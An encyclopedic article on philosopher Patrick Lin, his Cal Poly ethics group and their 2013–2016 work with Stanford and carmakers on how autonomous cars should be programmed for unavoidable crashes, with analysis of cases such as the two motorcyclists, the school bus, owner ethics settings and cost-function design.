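# Patrick Lin and the Cal Poly group on the ethics of autonomous cars

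## Lin, his Cal Poly group and their work with Stanford and carmakers

Patrick Lin is a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University (Cal Poly) in San Luis Obispo. From 2013 on, he argued that autonomous cars, which can drive for long periods without a human operator, will sometimes face unavoidable crashes, so their programmers must decide beforehand whom to put at risk. People tend to forgive a driver who swerves the wrong way in a panic, but Lin held that programmers bear more responsibility because they have a year or more to think the decision over. His argument drew attention partly because Google hoped to bring self-driving cars to the public by 2017, and few people in the industry had said openly what such a car should do when every option was bad. In the *Time* article *How to Make Driverless Cars Behave*, Newman (2014) wrote that Lin had "arguably thought about the ethics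 of driverless cars more than anyone."

### The group before cars

Lin directs Cal Poly's Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group, which studies the risks and social effects of new technologies. The group formed in 2007, after Lin came to the university, and at first dealt with nanotechnology, according to the campus news outlet Mustang News. It turned next to military robots, as interest in them grew during the Iraq War. Lin wrote a report on the ethics of military robots with Keith Abney, a philosophy lecturer at Cal Poly, and George Bekey, a retired engineering professor from the University of Southern California. The US Office of Naval Research funded the report, which came out in December 2008. Ryan Jenkins, a philosopher, joined the group several years later. His Cal Poly page lists autonomous weapons and driverless cars among his research fields.

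Before it turned to cars, the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group had spent years studying machines that might kill people. The earliest article on cars in its publication list is a piece Lin wrote for *Wired*, dated 30 July 2013. Activists were campaigning against "killer" military robots that did not yet exist, and Lin warned carmakers that they could face the same kind of backlash if they seemed not to take ethics seriously.

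### Five terms

Even crash-avoidance, which means braking or steering so that no collision happens, takes more than obeying the traffic code. In *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars*, an October 2013 essay for *The Atlantic* that the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith reposted on a Stanford website, Lin gives the example of a small branch sticking out over a highway. If there is no oncoming traffic, a human driver drifts a little into the opposite lane to pass it. A car programmed never to cross a double yellow line might stop dead instead, and the driver behind would run into it.

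Crash-optimization means choosing the least harmful collision when a car can no longer avoid one. Fortune (2016), reporting on a dinner at the Los Angeles Auto Show where Lin was among the experts, described a couch falling off the truck in front of you. You can't brake because a big rig is tailgating you. A sport-utility vehicle to your left could probably take the impact, but a sedan to your right might not.

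A car could settle such a case with a cost function, a formula that scores each possible action by its expected harm or other cost. The car then takes the action with the lowest score. In the simplest form, the software multiplies the probability of each possible outcome of an action by that outcome's cost and adds up the results. Suppose a squirrel runs into the road. In this example, with invented numbers, driving on will certainly kill it, at a cost of 1. Swerving hard carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing control and crashing, and the programmer has assigned that crash a cost of 100,000. Swerving therefore has an expected cost of 100, so the car drives on. The answer may change with a deer, because hitting one can wreck the car and injure the people in it. Sensors and crash statistics can supply the probabilities, but somebody has to choose the figure of 100,000. In Lin's view,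 that choice brings ethics into the software whether or not the programmer notices.

Consequentialism is the view that the right action is the one with the best results. A consequentialist rushing an injured friend to hospital on an empty road will speed without much regret, because speeding there does more good than harm. Driving by minimizing a cost function is also consequentialist, at least when the costs include only expected harm.

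The trolley problem is the standard test of that view. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can throw a switch that sends it down a siding, where it will kill one. A consequentialist throws the switch. An opponent can answer that throwing it kills someone, whereas standing by only lets people die, and that killing is worse. Spangler's *Morality, ethics of a self-driving car* (2017) describes a road version in which a car with failed brakes is heading for a crowded crosswalk. Pedestrians die if it continues, and occupants die if it swerves. Lin usually brought up the trolley problem early in his talks to companies, according to a press report excerpted in Stanford CIS's *Would You Pull the Trolley Switch?* He wanted to show engineers that better engineering would not settle every question.

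### How the chapter came about

Lin's main statement on the subject is a book chapter that grew out of a year at Stanford. The engineer Chris Gerdes directed the Center for Automotive Research at Stanford (CARS), which links Stanford researchers with the car industry, and ran a laboratory of self-driving research cars. Automated cars were expected to prevent a large share of the 33,000 deaths a year on US highways, and Gerdes thought that made the work moral enough. Around 2012, Bekey e-mailed him about ethics. Gerdes told Carrier Management that the subject at first seemed "a bit of a fringe topic." He changed his mind, and Lin spent his 2013–14 sabbatical with him, with the aim of making ethical thinking part of the team's design process.

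Gerdes was also one of the four core members of "Villa Ladenburg," a project on autonomous driving and society that the Daimler and Benz Foundation paid for between 2012 and 2014. The contributors met in Monterey, California, in February 2014 to present their work to one another, and Lin spoke on ethics on the 21st. The foundation presented the German volume on 5 May 2015 with a press release, *Gesellschaft, Mobilität und Zukunft* (Daimler und Benz Stiftung, 2015). An English edition followed in 2016.

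The Daimler und Benz Stiftung had close ties to the carmaker Daimler. The foundation's press invitation, *Autonomes Fahren* (2015), names Thomas Weber as both chair of its board of trustees and the member of Daimler's management board responsible for research. Lin still warned manufacturers that if they ignored ethics and a car behaved badly, a court could find them negligent.

In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, Lin (2016) writes that he will "mainly raise the questions" and does not presume to have definitive answers so early in the technology's life. He told *Time* much the same in 2014. He wrote to Newman that what mattered at that stage was for companies to be thoughtful about certain decisions and able to defend them, which he called "showing your math." The chapter gives no rule about whom to hit, but Lin does argue that choosing what to hit amounts to a form of targeting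 and that companies owe the public an explanation in advance.

### Talks and workshops, 2013 to 2016

During and after the Stanford year, Lin took this message directly to the companies. The table shows the main talks on cars from the list on the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group's website.

| Date | Host or event | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 7 November 2013 | CARS industry affiliates, Stanford | Lin's presentation "Ethics of Autonomous Cars" |
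| 12 December 2013 | CARS workshop on automated driving | Talk by Lin |
| 21 February 2014 | Villa Ladenburg project, Monterey | Talk by Lin |
| 27 February 2014 | Nissan Research Center, Silicon Valley | Public talk by Lin |
| 28 April 2014 | Bosch, Palo Alto | Talk by Lin |
| 29 April 2014 | Tesla headquarters, Palo Alto | Talk by Lin |
| 5 June 2015 | Stanford | Workshop "Toward Programming Ethics in Automated Vehicles" |
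| 14–15 September 2015 | Stanford | Closed workshop "Autonomous Vehicles and Ethics" |
| 7 December 2015 | Apple headquarters, Cupertino | Talk by Lin and Jenkins on ethics and autonomous systems |
| 19 July 2016 | Automated Vehicles Symposium, San Francisco | Half-day session on ethics, which the group organized |

The group wrote these entries as announcements, so they record plans. Other people confirm several of them. Newman mentions the briefings for Tesla and Bosch, and Mustang News lists Apple among the organizations the group has worked with. In *Ethics and Autonomous Cars*, an abstract he wrote after the Stanford year, Lin adds meetings with Google, Daimler and the insurer State Farm. He told Newman that industry people at his talks were often astonished to realize that driverless cars raised ethical questions at all.

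The workshop of 5 June 2015 was the larger of the two at Stanford. It is probably the one Carrier Management described as a meeting of 90 engineers and researchers, including people from Tesla and Google. The political theorist Alan Ryan, who was finishing a year of teaching at Stanford, also received an invitation. Ryan (2015) remarks in *Kant is my co-driver* that the conference title was ambiguous.

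The organizers planned the September event as a working meeting of about 30 invited people from universities, law and industry, according to their program, *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethics* (Center for Automotive Research at Stanford, 2015). They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Each session opened with a 15-minute briefing, followed by an hour of open discussion. Cal Poly, Stanford and the US National Science Foundation sponsored the project. Severson, a firm whose lawyer Gale Townsley spoke there on insurance, confirms the format and the number of participants.

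The agenda is the best public evidence of what Lin and his colleagues thought a carmaker had to decide. In the first session, participants were to discuss whether the car's "prime directive" should be to obey the law, avoid collisions, minimize net harm, or follow a set of conditional ethical rules, and what the car should do when the ethical response is illegal. A second session, on the numbers in a cost function, was to cover which classes of object the software should recognize, how much weight each should get and by what process, whether passengers or pedestrians deserve special status, and how to weigh damage to property against harm to people. A third was on whether owners might choose the weights themselves if nobody could agree on them, and whether a random-number generator had any role in settling dilemmas.

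The group spent the rest of the first day on liability. On the second, it discussed the "handoff problem," the difficulty of giving control back to a human who has stopped paying attention, and then abuse, including other drivers who play chicken with the car. Abney described that last worry to PBS with an example in which teenagers drive straight at an autonomous car because they know it will swerve, even off a cliff, and asked, "But should it?"

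The organizers also included objections to their own position in the program. The questions for the first session included whether rare cases matter and "Is it hyperbole that cars may have to make life-or-death decisions?" Critics pressed both points hard in the following years.

### Did any of it change a car?

The September meeting ran under a rule of anonymity, and Lin was not free to describe his conversations with Daimler, BMW, Tesla and Google, according to a press report excerpted in Stanford CIS's *Driverless cars must learn to take ethical route*. In that report he called the industry "generally much more sensitive to these ethical issues than outside observers," since its own money and reputation were at stake. By December 2017 he was more critical, telling Spangler that some automakers "simply deny that ethics is a real problem," although they make ethical judgments all the time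 when they decide which objects the car will detect, how it will predict what those objects do next and how it should react. Both remarks can be true of different companies, but he named none in either case.

The companies' statements from 2014 give little sign of an effect. Volvo told Newman that its cars would minimize the overall risk of an accident and, if unsure, come to a safe stop. BMW, Ford and Audi declined to comment. Gerdes said Stanford's industry partners had been more interested in other parts of its software than in the ethical part, though he thought this was starting to change. Ron Medford, Google's director of safety for self-driving cars, said in a wire story carried by Claims Journal (2014) that people were philosophizing about such dilemmas, but "we really haven't studied that issue."

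BMW is the closest to an exception. Lin told the same reporter that, as far as he knew, BMW was the only company he had spoken to that had formed an internal group on the question. Uwe Higgen, who headed BMW's technology office in Silicon Valley, confirmed that the company had brought together specialists in technology, ethics, social impact and law. Neither man said Lin's talks had led to this, and BMW may well have had its own reasons.

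The influence is easier to trace in Gerdes's laboratory, which worked on research cars. He told a Detroit-area industry conference that engineers and philosophers could talk to each other much better than anyone had expected, and that his team could take frameworks from philosophy and "map them to the actual software we were putting in the car," WardsAuto reported. CARS later ran a project on ethical programming, in which the engineer and ethicist Jason Millar worked on bringing philosophical knowledge into daily design work, according to Stanford News' *Stanford scholars, researchers discuss key ethical questions self-driving cars present*. There is no public evidence that the talks or workshops changed the behavior of any car that companies sell or run as a taxi.

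### The group today

The last event on autonomous cars in the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group's list of talks is a workshop in Prague in June 2019, although a later research grant and a 2022 edited book also dealt with the subject. In 2025 and 2026 the group has worked mainly on robot kitchens and cybersecurity in outer space. It held its third workshop on AI kitchens at the Vatican in May 2025 and scheduled a fourth for May 2026 at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Lin and two colleagues were due to speak on space cybersecurity at Vandenberg Space Force Base in California in March 2025.

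Jenkins made the group's most recent public comment on cars as the guest on Risllo Productions' *AI, From War to Wheels* (2025), a podcast episode of 14 December about AI in warfare and in autonomous vehicles. The group's lists, which it says are incomplete, contain no talk or article on cars by Lin since the 2022 book.

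## Lin's view: a rule for choosing what to hit is a form of targeting

At the start of his chapter, Lin imagines an autonomous car that is going too fast to stop. It will kill an eight-year-old girl if it swerves left, an 80-year-old grandmother if it swerves right, and both if it goes straight. He asks what you would program the car to do in such a case, however rare.

Many people would spare the girl because she has most of her life ahead of her, the grandmother has already had a full one, and a child is more innocent than almost any adult. The grandmother might even offer to die in her place. Lin accepts that these reasons have some force, but he doesn't think an engineer may act on them. In its code of ethics, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) pledges to treat everyone fairly and not to discriminate by age, race, religion, disability or several other traits.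 A film director has a good reason to turn adults away when casting a child's part, but Lin sees no such reason in a crash.

He also appeals to constitutions. The first two articles of Germany's constitution protect human dignity and the right to life, so he finds it difficult to see how German law could let a company sell a car that chose which of two people to hit based on age (Germany later drew up rules on this point). For the United States, he cites the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. This argument is weaker because the amendment binds governments, not private carmakers.

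A programmer might try to avoid the choice by having the car not swerve, but then two people die instead of one. Lin thinks this is much worse than killing one, even if prejudice decides which one. For readers who are still unsure, he adds 10 or 100 other pedestrians to the car's path. The car could also choose at random. Lin listed a random-number generator among the "novel solutions" he would consider in a talk on the subject. In the chapter, though, he finds arbitrary choice troubling too, because it leaves a life to chance when there may be reasons, however distasteful, to prefer one person over the other.

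His complaint about chance fits badly with what he has just said about age. If age is not a legitimate reason, a coin toss leaves out nothing that should count, and it gives the girl and the grandmother an equal chance. The complaint is stronger in cases, including several of his later ones, where the possible victims differ in something that plausibly does matter, such as how likely each is to survive.

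### Light cars and heavy cars

Lin's argument assumes that autonomous cars will sometimes face forced choices, situations in which every available action will probably harm someone. He expects some because braking or handing control back to a person won't always work. Hard braking on a wet road may make things worse. He also cites simulator experiments suggesting that a distracted person may need up to 40 seconds to grasp what is happening, while a typical accident allows one or two seconds. Critics dispute how often an autonomous car would face a forced choice, but if one does, its response will depend on software written beforehand.

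If the carmaker puts the occupants first, the car should hit whatever is lightest, because that harms them least. It should therefore hit a motorcycle or a Mini Cooper rather than a truck, and the girl rather than the grandmother. Sebastian Thrun, who founded Google's X laboratory, described such a rule in 2014, when he said that a Google car with no escape "would go for the smaller thing." Lin answered that the smaller thing might be a stroller or a small child, according to a press report quoted in Ethics Alarms' *Self Driving Car Ethics* (2017). In *Crashing into the Unknown* (2016), the lawyer Gurney describes a similar case, in which a car's brakes fail in a parking lot and it can hit a grocery store, a loaded shopping cart or a baby carriage. Hitting the carriage would damage the car least, so a rule based only on protecting the car and its occupants would probably kill the baby.

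If the carmaker instead puts everyone outside its car first, the car should hit the heavier vehicle or the one that better protects its occupants. In Lin's example, it would hit a Volvo SUV rather than a Ford Pinto, a model prone to exploding on impact. He thinks this rule may be easier to defend, both legally and ethically. It would make injuries to others less severe, which could mean fewer lawsuits, and whoever takes an autonomous car onto a public road has introduced the risk and arguably should bear most of the harm. But the owners of big, safe cars would be hit more often just because they care about safety or need room for a large family.

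Under either rule, a programmer has decided in advance that the car should hit one kind of vehicle or person rather than another, and every car with that software will follow the same rule. Lin calls this targeting. In 2014 he had openly compared such a system to the targeting algorithms in weapons, in a remark excerpted in Stanford CIS's *You or the pedestrian*. In the chapter he is a little more careful, saying only that crash-optimization "very much resembles" targeting.

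The rule "hit the safer car" still leaves the programmer to decide how to judge safety. Gurney compares a 2015 Mercedes E-Class sedan, which had the top safety award from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, with a 2011 Jeep Liberty, which had no award. The institute warns that a large vehicle without an award may protect people better than a small one with it. The car would therefore hit the Mercedes if its programmer went by ratings, but the Jeep if the programmer went by size. A carmaker that wants to pay less compensation has another reason to choose the Jeep, because a used one cost about $11,600 and the Mercedes started at $52,650 new. Gurney worries that cars would end up protecting the rich, even though nobody had set out to write such a rule.

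### The two motorcyclists

The best-known of these cases involves two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. The car must hit one of them, and its occupants are about equally safe either way. The rider without a helmet would probably die, so a car that minimizes harm swerves into the one who took the precaution of wearing a helmet.

The transportation researcher Goodall (2014) also used the helmet and safer-car cases in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, and objected that "those who paid for safety are targeted." Lin had read drafts of that paper, and his chapter cites Goodall's work. Lin adds that if autonomous cars are programmed to hit helmeted riders and safer cars, some riders may leave their helmets at home and some buyers may avoid Volvos. He also considers the reply that the car should hit the bareheaded rider, who was reckless and so deserves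 it more. Lin says this may be right, but it would support his point that the programmer has to weigh justice as well as harm.

The gain from hitting the helmeted rider is worth having, but it is smaller than the story suggests. According to the figures Gurney gives, a helmet reduces the risk of death by at least 22 percent and of brain injury by at least 41 percent. If a crash would kill half of all bareheaded riders, a 22 percent reduction means it would kill 39 percent of helmeted ones, so the rule would save about one life in every nine such crashes.

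Lin's worry that the rule would discourage riders from wearing helmets looks weak. A helmet protects its wearer in every crash, whereas few riders will ever be one of two people an autonomous car must choose between hitting, and Lin gives no evidence that anyone would change their habits. The rule would be unfair even if no one did, because riders who wear helmets would bear a risk for doing so.

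In July 2014 a robotics discussion group asked its readers about both cases, which Lin had described in *Wired*. The figures below come from the Open Roboethics initiative's *Results*.

| What the car should do | Two motorcyclists | SUV or compact car |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the better protected (helmeted rider, SUV) | 2% | 20% |
| Hit the less protected (bareheaded rider, compact car) | 10% | 3% |
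| Brake and do nothing else | 45% | 37% |
| Choose at random | 3% | not reported |
| Lack the ability to tell them apart | 30% | 25% |

On the question about the motorcyclists, 78 percent of respondents chose one of the last three answers, all of which leave helmets out of the decision. Seventy percent also rejected a general rule of hitting whoever is breaking traffic law, which would count against a rider without a helmet where the law requires one. But when the group asked for a general rule for unavoidable crashes, 52 percent favored minimizing overall harm. Another 20 percent put pedestrians first at the passengers' expense, and 13 percent put passengers first at the pedestrians' expense.

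The respondents were self-selected and the group gave no sample size, so the poll is poor evidence of what the public thinks. It does suggest that people can like "least harm" as a slogan but dislike it once they see whom it selects. Even that inference is uncertain, because the option that won 52 percent was worded as minimizing harm "by spreading out harms." Someone could consistently want risks spread around and object to putting them on the rider with the helmet.

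Lin also thinks that programming a car to ignore helmets is not enough. If the car has the information and could have saved a life by using it, the carmaker might be liable for not using it, so he suggests that the car may have to avoid collecting it at all. That would be hard, because a camera good enough to recognize a motorcyclist will usually record the rider's head too.

### The school bus and the cliff

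In another of Lin's cases, the person inside the car is also at risk. You are riding in your autonomous car on a narrow road beside a cliff when a school bus comes round the bend, partly in your lane. The bus carries 28 children and a driver, so 30 people are involved, including you. The car can brake and hit the bus, or it can drive off the cliff, which would certainly kill you.

A consequentialist compares expected deaths. If each of the 30 people has a one-in-three chance of dying in the collision, the expected deaths are 30 × 1/3 = 10. Driving off the cliff kills exactly one person, so the car should do that, and the same holds whenever the average chance of dying in the collision is greater than one in 30.

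Lin then replaces the bus with a car carrying five people, which makes six with you. He says that at "the same average odds" the right choice would be to stay on the road, but he has changed the odds from one in three to one in ten. At one in ten, the collision would cause 6 × 1/10 = 0.6 expected deaths, fewer than the one death if your car goes off the cliff. At one in three, it would cause 2, and your car should drive you off the cliff. Using one in ten throughout would fix the slip and preserve both of his verdicts, since hitting the bus would cause 3 expected deaths and hitting the car 0.6.

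The slip also shows how much the answer depends on the estimate. With six people involved, the answer changes at odds of one in six, so a car would have to predict the severity of a crash accurately enough to tell whether the odds were above or below that.

Lin doesn't object to the arithmetic, and he allows that driving off the cliff might be the most ethical thing you could do if you were at the wheel yourself. His objection is that the machine does it for you, when you never agreed to it and perhaps never knew it was possible. He calls such a sacrifice "perhaps noble if voluntary, but criminal if not." His own preferences lie somewhere in the middle. He wouldn't want his car to trade his life for one or two others, but he thought it "plain wrong" for a car to put its owner above any number of victims, according to remarks excerpted in Stanford CIS's *Should a Driverless Car Decide Who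 Lives or Dies?*

Lin's remedy is the same public explanation he asks of companies in general. Buyers who know that their car may be designed to sacrifice them can decide whether to accept that or, on some proposals, choose a setting themselves. This works reasonably well for owners, but much less well for the helmeted motorcyclist, who made no such choice. Lin says the industry should also tell the wider public that they could become victims, perhaps for the greater good. But hearing about a risk isn't the same as agreeing to it, so the consent argument is weakest for the people the car might target.

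### Deciding a year in advance

Lin has another reason for judging a programmed crash more harshly than a driver's mistake. In his example, your car has stopped at an intersection to let some children cross. A pickup truck is about to rear-end it, which would dent the car and might give you whiplash. The software is written to avoid such collisions when it safely can, so the car turns right. The truck continues through the crossing and kills a couple of the children. Lin compares this to taking away a shield that someone is holding up against gunfire.

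Few people would call it murder if a driver did the same after a glance in the mirror, but the programmer had a year or more to think about it. Lin says she either meant the software to work this way, which could look like premeditated homicide, or never noticed that it might, which could look like gross negligence. He has also conceded that this is "all untested law," as the World Economic Forum (2016) reported.

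Other writers agree that the timing matters. The philosopher Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, sets out a version of the argument by Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids, which starts from the law's leniency toward drivers who have no time to think. In Popular Science's *The Mathematics of Murder*, Michael Cahill, a professor at Brooklyn Law School, said he expected victims' families to attack decisions that companies had made "far in advance, in the comfort of corporate offices." Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, points out that planning ahead also has an advantage, because it lets people apply ethical principles for sharing out risk before a crash, when until now they could only judge a driver afterward.

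All this supports a higher standard of care for programmers, but it doesn't support Lin's choice between homicide and gross negligence. He leaves out the most likely possibility, which is that a careful programmer knows a dodging rule will very occasionally put someone else at risk, but keeps it after concluding that it prevents many more injuries than it causes. Engineers accept trade-offs like that in most safety equipment. The intersection case is also a poor argument against cost functions as such, because the mistake was to write a rule about rear-end collisions that left out the people in front. A car whose cost function included the children would have stayed where it was and been hit from behind, since whiplash is far less serious than two deaths.

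Lin's own version of the trolley problem is harder to resolve. You are driving by hand and are about to run over five pedestrians. The car's crash-avoidance system takes control and swerves, killing one person who had been in no danger. If the system had stayed off, you would have killed the five, and the manufacturer would only have let them die. Because the system intervenes, the manufacturer kills someone. Adding up all the consequences doesn't settle this case, and Lin says only that both answers are defensible.

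### Is targeting the right word?

The legal scholar Liu (2018), in *Three Types of Structural Discrimination Introduced by Autonomous Vehicles*, praises Lin's analysis but doubts that crash-optimization has to be targeting. Liu argues that targeting involves choosing a victim in advance and deliberately harming them, with few limits on how. A car in a forced choice has hardly any options and isn't meant to harm anyone in particular. Its programming also makes some outcomes more likely without determining which will happen.

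American tort law supports the same conclusion. Gurney asks whether the helmeted rider could sue for battery, which requires intent. In law, a person intends a harm if they want it or are substantially certain it will follow. Someone who bombs an office to kill one man, knowing a second man is inside, intends both deaths. A carmaker doesn't want anyone hurt. It may be practically certain that its software will someday steer a car into somebody, but courts apply the certainty test to a particular victim or a small group in a limited place. A baseball player knows he will hit a foul ball into the stands at some point in the season, but nobody thinks he has committed battery when it lands on a fan. Gurney concludes that courts should reject battery claims and deal with these crashes under other parts of tort law.

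Moral philosophers make a similar distinction. Gurney quotes Philippa Foot, who devised the trolley problem, on the difference between steering toward someone while "foreseeing that you will kill him" and making his death part of your plan. One test is whether the plan would still succeed if the victim escaped. The programmer's plan still succeeds if the helmeted rider leaps clear, but a soldier's plan fails if the target does. By this test, crash-optimization doesn't aim at anyone's death, and "premeditated homicide" is the wrong description.

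But Lin's argument doesn't depend on the homicide claim. It requires only that the preference be deliberate and systematic, which Liu ends up supporting. Human drivers who panic harm whoever happens to be nearby, but when thousands of cars run the same code, or learn similar habits from similar goals, the same sorts of people repeatedly bear more of the harm. Liu describes this as shifting benefits and burdens onto categories of people "in a relatively stable manner." A programmer can foresee that pattern without knowing any victim's name, and helmeted riders could fairly complain about it even if everyone at the company wished them well.

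The complaint would be decisive if some other rule burdened nobody in this way. Davnall recommends that the car always brake in a straight line, which ranks no one because the risk falls on whoever is in front. But in Lin's opening case, as he describes it, that rule kills both the girl and the grandmother, which he has already called much worse than killing one. He can't hold both that every ranking is unfair targeting and that refusing to rank is worse, unless he also accepts that some targeting is justified. His remarks about the greater good suggest that he does, but he never says how much targeting he would accept.

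A defender of least harm might say that everyone should accept the rule because it lowers the risk for people in general. *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* discusses an argument of this type, that rationally self-interested people could all agree to minimize harm. The argument is persuasive as long as nobody knows whether the car would swerve toward them or away from them. But the rider with the helmet does know, at least roughly, and she would be agreeing to a rule that works against her whenever the car has to choose between her and a rider without one.

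## Who should set a car's priorities: the maker, the owner or the law

Lin describes a case in which a car's safety system takes control from the driver and swerves, killing one pedestrian instead of five. The case leaves open who is responsible for the death. Lin explains the usual distinction between killing someone and letting them die. You kill someone when you are directly responsible for a death that wouldn't have happened without you. You let someone die when the events leading to the death were already under way and you neither started nor controlled them. Many people think killing is worse, and Lin suspects courts do too. In that case, the carmaker would face greater legal risk if the system swerves than if it stays off.

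A company that worried only about lawsuits might therefore program the system not to intervene, and four more people would die. Gerdes takes the legal risk seriously, saying in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) that a manufacturer whose car took one life to save five would "probably face significant liability." But the distinction protects a carmaker less than a passer-by who happens upon an emergency at a railway switch, because the carmaker foresaw the emergency, built a system that could act, and chose when that system would stay off. Lin holds programmers to a higher standard because they make their decisions in advance, and a decision to do nothing can be one of them.

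Goodall (2014), in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, raises a milder version of the problem by asking whether a car should expose its own passengers to a small risk to spare other road users an equal or larger one. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, which follows Lin's chapter in the same volume, note that every autonomous car they know of has an emergency switch that returns control to the driver. They ask whether a car that predicts a crash should hand over to someone who was busy with something else. Some aircraft designers have given final control to the pilot and others to the machine.

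Lin doesn't say what the safety system should do, and falls back on his general advice that companies explain and defend their reasoning in advance. That would make a carmaker easier to hold to account, but it wouldn't show that the carmaker should be the one to decide. A company could publish a clear argument for putting its customers first, and a pedestrian could understand it and still object. Lin partly concedes this when he writes that people can't use engineering to discover the relative value of the things a car might hit, and have to set those values themselves and ideally agree on them.

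### An ethics setting for the owner

Some people would leave the choice to the owner, who paid for the car and may die in it. With an ethics setting, an owner could tell the car to protect her life above all others, count everyone equally, or minimize property damage or her own legal liability. Lin accepts that owners may reasonably expect a car to owe them "allegiance," though he doubts that this applies to a city bus or a fire truck. Carmakers would also like letting owners choose if it moved the blame to their customers.

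Lin discussed the idea in an August 2014 *Wired* essay, "Here's a Terrible Idea: Robot Cars With Adjustable Ethics Settings." He cited a survey in which, by his account, 44 percent of respondents preferred a personalized setting and only 12 percent wanted the manufacturer to decide. The figures come from Robohub's 2014 reader poll, *My (autonomous) car, my safety*. Jason Millar, who later worked at CARS, helped write it. Readers imagined riding alone toward a narrow tunnel when a child trips and falls at the entrance. The car can go straight and kill the child, or swerve into the wall and kill the passenger. Sixty-four percent would have it go straight, and almost half of all respondents called the choice easy. The most common reason for going straight, at 32 percent, was that the child was at fault for being there.

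The poll's next question was who should make such decisions, not whether people want a setting. One respondent suggested that buyers could choose by picking a brand whose values they liked. Lin also left out the 33 percent who chose lawmakers. Together with the 12 percent who chose manufacturers, they slightly outnumber the 44 percent who chose passengers. The respondents were volunteers from a robotics website, so the poll is weak evidence that the public wants to set its own cars' ethics.

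Lin had several objections to such a setting. It might not protect the manufacturer, because a victim could still sue the company for writing an algorithm that made her a target and for letting the owner switch it on. It might also be bad for the owner, because deciding at home that other people should be hit first shows forethought, which can turn a lesser offense into murder. Lin also worried that owners might be offered other settings, such as a preference for rich people over poor ones or for one religion over another. If a company isn't allowed to offer those, somebody other than the owner has to decide which settings are acceptable.

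Millar replied in the same magazine with an analogy to medicine. A doctor explains the reasonable treatments and the patient chooses, because people have a right to decide what happens to their own bodies. A doctor who chose for the patient would be paternalistic, even if the choice was medically sound. Millar thinks an engineer who settles the tunnel case without asking the passenger makes the same mistake.

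The comparison with a patient's informed consent works only if the owner tells the car to swerve, because she is then accepting a risk to her own body. If she tells it to go straight, she is deciding what happens to the child's body, and no hospital lets a patient make that kind of decision for another patient. Informed consent therefore supports letting owners take on more risk than the law requires of them, but not letting them pass risk to other people.

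Letting owners choose could also leave them all worse off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each forced choice is between saving one occupant and saving two people outside. Each person has a yearly chance of one in a million of being the occupant and two in a million of being one of the people outside. If all cars protect their occupants, everyone's yearly risk of death is two in a million. If all cars save the larger number, it is one in a million. Yet whatever the others do, each owner can cut her own risk by one in a million by choosing to protect herself, and if every owner does so, everyone's risk is twice what it would be if all cars saved the larger number.

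That is an argument for a single setting required by law. *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* rejects both mandatory and personal settings and defends having none. But a car without a setting will still do something in a forced choice, a point Gerdes makes about carmakers that say they are programming safety and not trolley problems. Some of them use "responsibility-sensitive safety," a set of distance-keeping rules that would prevent all collisions if everyone followed them. When someone breaks the rules and a crash becomes unavoidable, the software still produces some behavior, whether or not anybody designed it. As a compromise, Millan Blanquel designed software in a thesis that fits a car partly to its user's views about harm to self and others but keeps it within legal limits.

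### Costs and constraints

Whoever sets the priorities, an engineer has to turn them into commands to the steering, brakes and accelerator. Gerdes and Thornton found this easier than they had expected. They work with optimal control, a method first developed for rockets, in which software looks for the commands that minimize a cost function. For a car that is simply following a path, the function might be

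J = C₁ × (sum of squared distances from the path) + C₂ × (sum of changes in steering angle).

The engineer chooses the weights C₁ and C₂. A larger C₂ makes the car steer more gently but follow the path less closely. The two engineers represent consequentialism by adding expected harm to the sum as another term to minimize.

Gerdes and Thornton don't think one cost function is enough. The car would have to predict injuries from laser-scanner data that may not show what an object is. Very large costs also cause mathematical problems. If hitting a pedestrian has a million times the cost of turning the wheel sharply, the software may produce extreme or rapidly changing commands. Writing "do not hit pedestrians" as a constraint, which applies however sharply the car has to steer, makes more sense. A constraint resembles a duty in deontological ethics, the view that some acts are required or forbidden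 whatever their results.

When constraints conflict, no action satisfies them all. Engineers handle this with soft constraints, which normally hold, but when the car can't avoid breaking one, the software replaces it with a very high penalty. The car's ethics are therefore mixed, because it follows its duties until they clash and then compares penalties.

A car could be programmed to treat traffic laws as costs to weigh against other costs, or as constraints it must obey. People mostly treat them as costs. They roll through stop signs, drive a few miles per hour over the limit and cross a double yellow line to get past a double-parked van. The choice matters in Lin's example of a branch sticking out over the highway. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that crossing the double yellow line has a cost of 5 when the other lane is empty, and that braking carries a 10 percent chance of a rear-end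 crash, which has a cost of 100. Braking then has an expected cost of 10, so a car that treats the law as a cost would cross the line, while one that treats it as a constraint would brake.

- If the law is a cost, crossing costs 5 and braking has an expected cost of 0.10 × 100 = 10, so the car crosses.
- If the law is a constraint, crossing isn't allowed, so the car brakes and accepts the expected cost of 10.

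The car's choice depends on the numbers as well as on whether a rule is written as a constraint or a cost. If the chance of a rear-end crash were below 5 percent, or if the programmer had set the cost of crossing above 10, the car would brake under either approach. Gerdes and Thornton favor constraints for collisions and costs for traffic laws. In their simulations, an obstacle blocks a car's lane on a two-lane road. With hard constraints on both lane boundaries, the car stops and becomes part of the obstruction. With soft constraints, it can pass on the left in a passing zone if nothing is coming, or use the shoulder if the left lane is too dangerous.

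For crashes, Gerdes and Thornton propose three ranked rules modeled on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The car should not hit a pedestrian or cyclist. It should not hit another vehicle, unless avoiding the vehicle would mean hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. It should not hit any other object, unless avoiding the object would break one of the first two rules. The car only has to sort what it detects into these classes, so it doesn't need to check for helmets or estimate injuries. They admit that the rules won't always produce the best result, because a minor injury to a pedestrian might matter less than severe damage to property.

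This removes Lin's worry about the two motorcyclists, but the ranking is still targeting in his sense, since it systematically directs the car to hit other cars rather than pedestrians. That choice needs a defense, though it is easy to give one. The rules also don't cover the choice between the girl and the grandmother, who are both pedestrians. Something else in the cost function would break the tie, possibly the preference for smooth steering.

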